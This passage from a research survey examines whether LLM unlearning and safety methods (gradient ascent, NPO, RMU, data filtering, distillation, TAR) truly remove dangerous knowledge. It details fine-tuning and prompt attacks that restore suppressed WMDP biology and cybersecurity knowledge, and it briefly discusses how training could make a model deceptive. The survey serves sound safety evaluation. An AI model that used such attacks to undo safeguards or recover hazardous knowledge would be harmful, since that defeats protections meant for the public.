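Gradient ascent literally inverts the training signal, making the forget set less probable by minimising this loss:

L_GA = E[log π(x)]

Here x is a text from the forget set, π is the model in training and E is the average over the set. A log probability has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the loss indefinitely. Developers usually add ordinary training on the retain set to protect the model's other abilities. This variant is called gradient difference.

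Gradient ascent also has the wrong objective. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about an invented author whose father was a radiologist. Asked which of the author's books showed this influence most, the original model named the right book (log-likelihood score −0.007), a model retrained without the author made up a plausible title (−1.0), and a collapsed model repeated the word "keen" (−1.5). Gradient ascent favours the lowest score, so it rewards gibberish over the answer of a model that never knew the author.

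Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, weakens the push as it succeeds. It keeps the half of DPO that penalises rejected answers and drops the half that rewards preferred ones:

L_NPO = −(2/β) E[log σ(−β log [π(x) / ρ(x)])]

The reference, ρ, is the model before unlearning. Differentiating this loss shows that NPO pushes each text down in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with the push multiplied by

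w = 2π(x)^β / (π(x)^β + ρ(x)^β)

This weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the text becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, it is 0.40 when the text is a millionth as likely as it was originally. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) object in *BLADE* that the push never quite reaches zero. Their own loss stops acting on a token once the model is uncertain enough about which token belongs in that position. Lu and colleagues add that NPO, like gradient ascent, still pushes the model towards unlikely text, which may be gibberish.

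Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, scrambles the network's hidden states instead of lowering probabilities directly:

L_RMU = E[Σ ‖h(t) − c u‖²]

Here h(t) is the hidden state at token t, u is a random direction, c sets how far along u the target lies, and the sum is over the tokens of a text. Minimising the loss moves the hidden states for all the forget texts towards one meaningless point, while a second term keeps the hidden states for other text where they were. The loss can reach its minimum even if the weights still encode every fact in the forget set.

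### What would a model score if it knew nothing?

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that researchers use as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. A model that scores far below that must be avoiding the right answers or failing to answer properly, so its score doesn't show that it knows less than a model that guesses.

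TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, has 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs and then try to make it forget some of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them in pre-training.

TOFU answers are sentences, so there is no fixed chance score. The closest equivalent is the score of a model trained without the forgotten authors. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report this score for Llama-3.2-1B with 1% of the authors left out. Its answers about those authors scored 0.41 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. The score is probably this high because TOFU answers repeat much of the question. An unlearned model that scores well below 0.41 is therefore doing worse than a model that was never trained on those authors.

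### How quickly does the knowledge return?

A relearning test fine-tunes an unlearned model briefly and measures how much of the lost knowledge comes back. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, which originally answered 64.8% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Das and Roy unlearned the subject separately with gradient ascent and with their own method, LOCUS, then fine-tuned each resulting model on 100 biology questions that were not in the test.

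| Fine-tuning steps | Accuracy after gradient ascent | Accuracy after LOCUS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 40.1% |
| 25 | 61.0% | 44.5% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 51.2% |
| 100 | 64.5% | 58.4% |

Gradient ascent had lowered the model's score by 25.9 points, and 25 steps reversed 85% of that drop. The effect of LOCUS lasted longer, but about three quarters of it was gone by step 100. Neither method had lowered the score to 25% even before those steps.

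LOCUS first locates the parts of the network that matter most to a dangerous answer by swapping hidden states between a dangerous question and a harmless one on the same topic. It then removes the directions in which the two kinds of question differ, avoiding those that the model's general abilities also use, and finishes with a short round of training on about 1% of the weights in those parts. The model kept 95.8% of its general performance, compared with 87.4% after gradient ascent.

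Das and Roy also used linear probes to try to read the right answers from the hidden states. In the layers that LOCUS had edited, the probes were correct about 31.5% of the time, compared with about 68% after gradient ascent. But the model's accuracy still climbed back to 58.4% after LOCUS, so low probe accuracy is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

It is less clear how much of this recovery was new learning. A model never trained on biology would presumably gain something from 100 biology questions, and Das and Roy did not measure that gain.

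*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recounts an earlier result by Łucki and colleagues that is harder to explain as new learning. RMU had cut a model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 64.4% to 29.9%, but fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set brought it back to 62.4%. Five examples on other topics can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of biology questions.

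### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that there is no reliable baseline for judging relearning speed. If knowledge returns in 25 training steps, it may have been hidden, or it may just be easy to learn. Retraining on the forgotten facts also risks teaching them again.

They therefore split the facts to be unlearned into two groups, T and V. After unlearning both, they retrained the model on T and tested it on V. They chose facts that reveal little about each other, such as the years of unrelated events, so learning T should not help with V if unlearning has removed the facts. But if the model has only learned to withhold them, retraining on T may undo this and bring back V too. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, an essay by one of the paper's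 two authors, explains that retraining should make the model "try" to answer.

The paper also gives a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer, Y, nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If θ stands for the weights before unlearning and U(θ) for the weights afterwards, unlearning has removed the answer when

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, even someone with full access to the weights could only guess the year. High accuracy on V shows that the information was still in the weights, but low accuracy doesn't prove that it was gone, because the retraining may have failed to recover it.

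Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts from ordinary prose, but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

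For knowledge from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method on all three datasets: dates, academic subjects and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. In one run, RMU was so strong that accuracy on the knowledge the model should have kept fell to 25%, yet retraining still recovered the dates.

The recovery rate slightly overstates the failure because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 65%, a model that guesses at random still has a recovery rate of 38%. A rate of 88% then means an accuracy of 57%, or about 80% of the original model's lead over chance, so most of the knowledge survived by either measure.

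The results were different for facts that the model had learned only in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it randomly generated birthdays and then unlearned them. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the models unlearned with those two methods got fewer than 35% of the held-out birthdays right. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining. The two methods had therefore come close to removing the birthdays, as far as this test can measure.

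Deeb and Roger suspect that information added by fine-tuning is relatively superficial and so easier to reverse. They had only one dataset that the model learned through fine-tuning, but they warn that such datasets can make unlearning look more robust than it is. TOFU is another such dataset.

Their test could miss facts that are hidden one by one, each in a different part of the network. To check this, they stored birthdays in the first half of a network, then ran unlearning on only the second half while training it to keep other birthdays from the same source. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test is also unsuitable for skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent facts.

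### Harmless data that revives forgotten content

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case of benign relearning from Hu and colleagues. A model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters.

Yoon and colleagues found two problems with the evidence that a shared topic explains the recovery. That evidence came from a benchmark called BLUR, where training on data closer to the forgotten topic revived more of it. BLUR's datasets differed in size, and it tested each model after one pass through its data, so models with larger datasets got more training. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss the peak.

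When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the highest score, related topics lost most of their advantage. In the Harry Potter test, even the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" revived about as much of the unlearned knowledge as text about Harry did.

One proposal is that the form of the retraining sentences matters more than their topic in bringing back unlearned answers. A test on the TOFU benchmark had Llama-2-7B unlearn ten authors, then checked whether retraining made it give their full names again. One set of retraining data asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors. In one comparison using gradient ascent, questions about the same authors never brought the names back, while name questions about other authors did so within a few updates.

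This is surprising, because the questions about the same authors contained the missing names, such as one asking where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The name questions about other authors did not contain these names, and a model is very unlikely to produce an invented full name exactly by chance. The names must have come from the model's weights, so this is some of the best evidence that unlearning had blocked access to knowledge without removing it.

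It is weaker evidence about sentence form in general, because the two sets also differed in the task they gave the model. Unlearning may have taught the model to avoid answering name questions, and practice at name questions would undo that. Yoon and colleagues also measure form crudely, by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another. By this measure, Latin filler is about as similar to the Harry Potter questions as text about Harry is.

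Feng and colleagues also found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues propose paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning it. This suppressed benign relearning and also made forgetting faster. The result fits Huang and colleagues' finding that a behaviour is easier to reverse when the training behind it was narrow.

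*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that even fine-tuning on unrelated school mathematics problems increased WMDP accuracy for five of six unlearning methods. For one of the six, general knowledge also improved, so the model may just have become better at tests. Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine on closer reading. The rest had contradictory reasoning or were degenerate text, so multiple-choice scores can exaggerate how much knowledge has returned.

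### Dominant and minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, suggest why unlearning is so fragile. They recorded the activations inside Llama-3.1-8B as it read the forget set, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these activations varied most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and the remaining minor components each accounted for very little.

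Gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along the dominant components. Retraining then reversed often more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along minor components. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that retraining reverses along component k:

recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

Here σ_k² is the variance along the component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c σ_k² is 0.1 for a dominant component, 25 steps of retraining reverse 92% of the change along it. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same 25 steps reverse only 2.5%, and reaching 92% would take 2,500 steps.

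Dominant components reflect what many texts have in common, so almost any similar training example affects them. Minor components carry details specific to particular texts. This could also help explain benign relearning, since text with the same form as the forget set probably shares its dominant components.

The proposed remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. Xiao and colleagues evaluated MCU with Deeb and Roger's test and found that it did little by itself. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, accuracy after retraining was 54.6% with RMU alone and 53.9% with RMU plus MCU, compared with 57.6% for the original model.

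MCU worked much better when combined with CIR, an earlier method that filters dominant components out of the training gradient. The table shows accuracy after retraining. The unlearning loss in these runs pushes the outputs of the network's neuron layers away from their original directions.

| Forgotten knowledge | Original model | Loss alone | With CIR | With CIR and MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 55.8% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
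| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 58.8% | 29.7% | 26.4% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 51.5% | 39.4% | 30.9% |

CIR brought most of the improvement. With both methods, accuracy on biology stayed within two points of chance after retraining, and the model's general knowledge score hardly fell. This is the strongest result here for removing knowledge learned in pre-training, which earlier methods had failed to do.

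Xiao and colleagues checked that the dominant components were responsible by removing the same number of middle-ranking or random directions instead. Accuracy on cybersecurity then returned to about 37%, no better than with CIR alone. Their formula suggests that a patient attacker could still reverse the change along minor components. They argue that such an attack would fail because the retraining signals along those components cancel out across examples, but this argument relies on a simplified, linear model of training.

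### Access restored, or knowledge taught again?

Feng and colleagues doubt that recovery proves as much as many papers assume. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about the authors beforehand. A relearning test on this data would have counted the same rise as recovered knowledge. (The question set has ten questions per author, so some of the test questions may have been about authors the model had just studied.)

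Prompts can also introduce information. Łucki and colleagues used an optimised 100-token prompt to bring an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a prompt can carry about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 needed to encode the correct answers. In their own test, they optimised a prompt on a copy of a small Llama model that had memorised the biology questions. The same prompt raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge, although this one might also have helped the model use knowledge it already had.

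Several controls help to separate restored access from new learning:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Give a model that never had the knowledge the same retraining | Gains that any model would make from the new data |
| Test on facts that are independent of the retraining data | Answers learned or inferred during retraining |
| Measure general ability before and after | A general improvement at tests |
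| Read full answers as well as scoring multiple-choice letters | Lucky guesses and broken text |

Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment used the first two controls. The first is unavailable for most knowledge from pre-training, because nobody has a comparable model whose training left out only that subject. The case against the standard methods therefore depends mostly on independent facts. That evidence is strong, because the dates of unconnected events, the invented names and the answers that returned after five unrelated examples are all hard to explain as new learning.

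### Methods that resist relearning

A model may fail to relearn because the knowledge is gone, or because the unlearning method has made the model bad at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, check for the second possibility by also teaching each unlearned model new tasks, such as sorting news stories by subject.

Their method, update-matched unlearning (UMU), simulates the attack during training. It retrains a copy of the model on the forgotten answers, records how the weights change, and applies the same change to both the defended model and an undefended reference. UMU then trains the defended model so that, after the change, it still does not produce the forgotten answers but matches the changed reference on everything else.

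Comparing the defended model with an unchanged reference instead would penalise ordinary learning. With Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU, the strongest version of that approach scored 9.7 out of 100 on the forgotten answers after retraining, slightly better than UMU's 11.3 (lower is better). But it reached only 74.4% on the news task, compared with UMU's 84.6%, so measuring relearning alone would have favoured the model that had become worse at learning.

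The next table shows how closely Qwen3-4B's answers matched the correct ones on TOFU, measured by ROUGE-L out of 100. The original model scored 92.2. Retraining used a tenth of the forget set, and the test used the rest.

| Unlearning method | Before retraining | After retraining | After retraining, with UMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 20.0 | 44.8 | 24.6 |
| RMU | 14.6 | 89.1 | 53.0 |
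| NPO | 19.0 | 18.8 | 15.8 |

Almost everything came back after RMU, and UMU prevented only about half of the return. Little came back after NPO, even without UMU. This agrees with Deeb and Roger's birthday results, where most facts were also recoverable after RMU but not after other methods.

However, NPO's score stays below 20, which suggests that the model is still avoiding answers that resemble the right ones, or that its output is damaged, rather than that it has lost the forgotten authors. A model that had simply lost them should write fluent wrong answers that share many words with the right ones, and a little retraining should make them more similar. The model that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues trained without these authors scored about 41 on the same share of TOFU, though the comparison is rough because it was a smaller model from another family.

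Li and colleagues' results on their other benchmark, FaithUn, raise the same doubt. FaithUn covers facts about real people that models learned in pre-training, which Li and colleagues test with multiple-choice questions. Every unlearned model scored exactly 0%, although guessing would get some questions right. After retraining, Qwen3-4B rose to 26.0% with gradient difference alone and to only 5.6% with UMU. UMU made the suppression last much better, but a model that had never known these people should have scored higher.

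Lasting suppression may be enough if the aim is to keep dangerous knowledge from users. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. Suppression is less suitable when someone asks a company to delete their personal data. Lu and colleagues point out that if a model answers questions about a person with a stock refusal, anyone can see that the person has asked to be forgotten.

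## What makes the loss of a behaviour last, and how could it be shown?

Safety training and unlearning both start from a network that already has the unwanted ability. Varied training examples and methods such as PEARL make suppression last longer, but they are not designed to remove the ability from the weights. To try to make the ability hard to recover, developers can leave the relevant text out of pre-training, copy an unlearned model into a fresh network, or train a safeguard against simulated attempts to undo it.

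### Filtering the pre-training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on dual-use biology (which has both peaceful and dangerous uses). Their first filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training collection. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the last stage of pre-training, and those classified as harmless were restored. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

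In ordinary tests, filtering did about as well as circuit breaking, a method applied after pre-training that pushes the hidden states for dangerous text away from their original directions. Both greatly reduced scores on WMDP's biology questions but had little effect on general knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues found the difference when they trained the models further. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. Even training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not teach the filtered models the biology they had missed.

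O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain. WMDP and its training texts cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering whole documents out of training data also removes the harmless text in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better in larger models.

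These ratios describe how far behind a model is when pre-training ends, and it may still catch up quickly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, counted how many tokens of medical research articles a filtered model had to be trained on before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model. They also tested combining filtering with a penalty, taking one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical documents after every 50 steps of ordinary pre-training on filtered text.

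| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

With the added penalty, the largest model needed about twenty times as much training to catch up as it did with document filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker penalty and stricter token filtering at this size, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. The model's predictions of general text were hardly worse, but it did somewhat worse on biology questions than with filtering alone.

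Gradient ascent seems to work much better during pre-training than on a finished model, where Das and Roy found it easy to reverse.

Even so, two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to pre-train the largest model. Filtering also looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the two tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning enough medicine to answer questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the retraining and tested the models on medical questions, the penalised model kept its advantage over the document-filtered model but ended level with the token-filtered one.

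Filtering pretraining data can also have a selective effect in models trained on proteins rather than text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving out viral proteins made models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and that the effect was larger in bigger models.

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers filter their pre-training data to some extent. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned filtering harmful content gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a released model lacks some dangerous knowledge or has only been trained not to use it.

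### What filtering cannot keep out

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and paired each with a research abstract containing the answer. Filtered models did well on these questions. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of methods held up when the researchers trained the models further and then asked the questions with the abstracts.

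The same applies to models with search tools, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. The added danger may be limited, because a person who can search for a text can also read it without the model.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on general dispositions. In work discussed by O'Brien and colleagues, Maini and colleagues filtered toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of one of these models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

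O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a scientific fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never reads those documents can't easily work it out. A disposition such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge. The same is true of deceit. To deceive someone, a model has to know what that person believes and write a plausible false sentence. It can learn both from novels, history and ordinary conversation, and removing all of these from its training data would make the model much less useful. Further training could teach the model to use these abilities deceptively, even if it had never read about deception.

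Rathi and Radford found that models with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. This suggests that, in medicine, a model doesn't have to know about a danger to refuse to help with it.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering requires sorting the whole pre-training collection and training a new model on what remains. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, propose a method that needs far fewer labels. It uses distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate the output probabilities of a "teacher".

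One experiment shows why unlearning is so fragile. Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages, until the two gave almost identical predictions. By the usual standard this was perfect unlearning. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one. The same happened when the unlearned skills were multiplication and division.

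A student that started from random weights and imitated the same English-only teacher learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. Both students learned from the same outputs, so the one that began as a bilingual model must have learned Korean faster because of its old weights.

The proposed method is therefore to unlearn an ability in the usual way and then distil the result into a new network. This student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, which show little of an ability that has been well suppressed. Students relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than their teachers, and sometimes almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data. They resisted relearning less well when the teacher was poor, as in an arithmetic test where a teacher unlearned with RMU solved only 62% of the problems it was meant to keep solving and still solved 6.8% of those it was meant to unlearn.

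A cheaper version, called UNDO, only partly erases the old network:

θ_new = (1 − α) θ + α β N

Here θ stands for the unlearned weights, N is random noise and β sets the strength of the noise. As α rises from 0 to 1, the weights go from unchanged to pure noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. A higher α makes the suppressed ability harder to recover, but the repair takes more compute. At its strongest, UNDO matched retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the data.

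That would still be very expensive for a leading model, and these experiments used networks of only about 100 million parameters. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge but lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88% on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too briefly, as they used text equal to just 0.015% of the original pre-training data.

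### Training against simulated tampering

Developers can also rehearse the attack. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduce TAR, which starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning. At each step, TAR fine-tunes a copy of the model to recover the forbidden knowledge, then changes the original so that the same attack would work less well. It minimises

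λ₁ E[L_attacked(attack(θ))] + λ₂ L_keep(θ)

The first loss is low when the model still lacks the targeted knowledge after the simulated attack. The second is low when the model still has its other abilities before the attack. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two losses.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack. The table shows average accuracy on WMDP, where guessing gives 25%. The last column gives accuracy on other subjects before any attack.

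| WMDP subject | Original model | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

TAR lasted much better than RMU, though it lowered scores on other subjects by about 11 points. But an average over attacks can mislead, because an attacker needs only one that works, and TAR was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning not included in its training.

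In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the published attacks on TAR's biology model, running each five times with different random seeds. The original paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third succeeded only partly. In the new tests, the best run of each attack brought accuracy above 60%. RepNoise, another defence, also failed in some runs when only the order of the training data changed. Both defences held up less well when Qi and colleagues used a standard training program in place of the original code.

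Some of the suppressed knowledge could be recovered without retraining. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP biology in the usual format but over 45% in its normal chat format. Tamirisa and colleagues later released a version without this flaw, but it gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" and scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model. Some of its apparent ignorance of biology may therefore have been general damage.

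Qi and colleagues also found that TAR seemed to work largely by destabilising the first steps of retraining. Once an attack got past those steps, the model relearned smoothly.

Later defences have not solved the problem. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, five with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Every model became highly compliant with harmful requests under at least one kind, while keeping at least 90% of its score on a general test. The paper also cites a review which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of training steps or more, but that the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers test them. *TamperBench* focuses on refusals and does not cover models trained on filtered data.

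### Comparing the cost of recovery

The most direct evidence of removal compares two costs:

r = training needed to restore the ability / training needed to teach it to a model that never had it

In a hypothetical example, an unlearned model needs 50 steps to regain a skill, and a similar model that never had the skill needs 5,000 steps to reach the same score. Then r, the ratio of the first number to the second, is 1%, so the unlearned model had kept nearly everything it needed and the skill was only suppressed. If both models had needed 50 steps, r would be 100%, and the fast recovery would show only that the skill is easy to learn.

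One way of retraining is not enough. Suppose that researchers try three:

| Retraining method | Unlearned model | Never-trained model | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,800 steps | 5,000 steps | 96% |
| B | 900 steps | 4,500 steps | 20% |
| C | 50 steps | 5,000 steps | 1% |

Method C shows that unlearning had not removed the skill, although researchers who tried only method A would conclude that it had. A claim of removal should therefore rest on the lowest value of r that a serious search can find, and it may need revising if someone finds a better method.

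r can also be high because the model has become bad at learning. Suppose researchers have only the result from method A, and they also teach both models an unrelated skill. The never-trained model needs 1,000 steps and the unlearned model needs 10,000. The unlearned model is now ten times slower at learning in general, yet it relearned the old skill slightly faster than the never-trained model learned it. Dividing 96% by ten gives a corrected r of roughly 10%, which again points to suppression. Li and colleagues' test of learning on new tasks checks for this general slowdown.

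Researchers usually lack a comparison model, but *Deep Ignorance* provides one for biology. O'Brien and colleagues released models with the same architecture trained on filtered and unfiltered data, so a researcher can make the unfiltered model unlearn biology and test whether it relearns the subject faster than the filtered model learns it. They already found this faster relearning with circuit breaking, which took far less training to undo than filtering did.

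For dispositions, r is much less informative. A model never trained to insult people can already write insults, so it may need only 60 examples to start doing so regularly. If a penalised model needs 55, r is 92%, even though both models could write insults from the start. In such cases a developer can show at most that the suppression lasts.

### Other checks on a claim of removal

Random variation alone can make an effective attack look ineffective. An attack that works in 30% of runs will fail in a single run 70% of the time, and in all of five runs 17% of the time. Five failed runs in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 45%. Evaluators therefore need to repeat each attack and report the worst result as well as the average.

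Tests also need to use different kinds of prompts. For example, the TAR model scored higher in chat format, and Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment only with coding prompts. Tests that supply the missing information in the prompt measure something else, because a model can pass them without having kept any of that knowledge.

Both high and low scores can mislead. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% on WMDP biology, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A score near chance may come from general damage to the model rather than a loss of the targeted knowledge, so evaluators should also test related harmless subjects.

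Finally, researchers can look inside the network. If a probe can extract the forgotten facts more accurately from the unlearned model's hidden states than from those of a model never trained on them, some trace has probably survived. A failed probe is much weaker evidence that the facts are gone, as the recovery after LOCUS illustrated. O'Brien and colleagues note that little research has examined how a network that never learned something differs internally from one that only suppresses it.

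Qi and colleagues recommend stating exactly which attacks a safeguard has withstood. They compare this to the rating of household safes, where the grade TL-15 means a safe resisted an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly report the amount of training, the kinds of data and the number of repeated runs that failed to bring an ability back.
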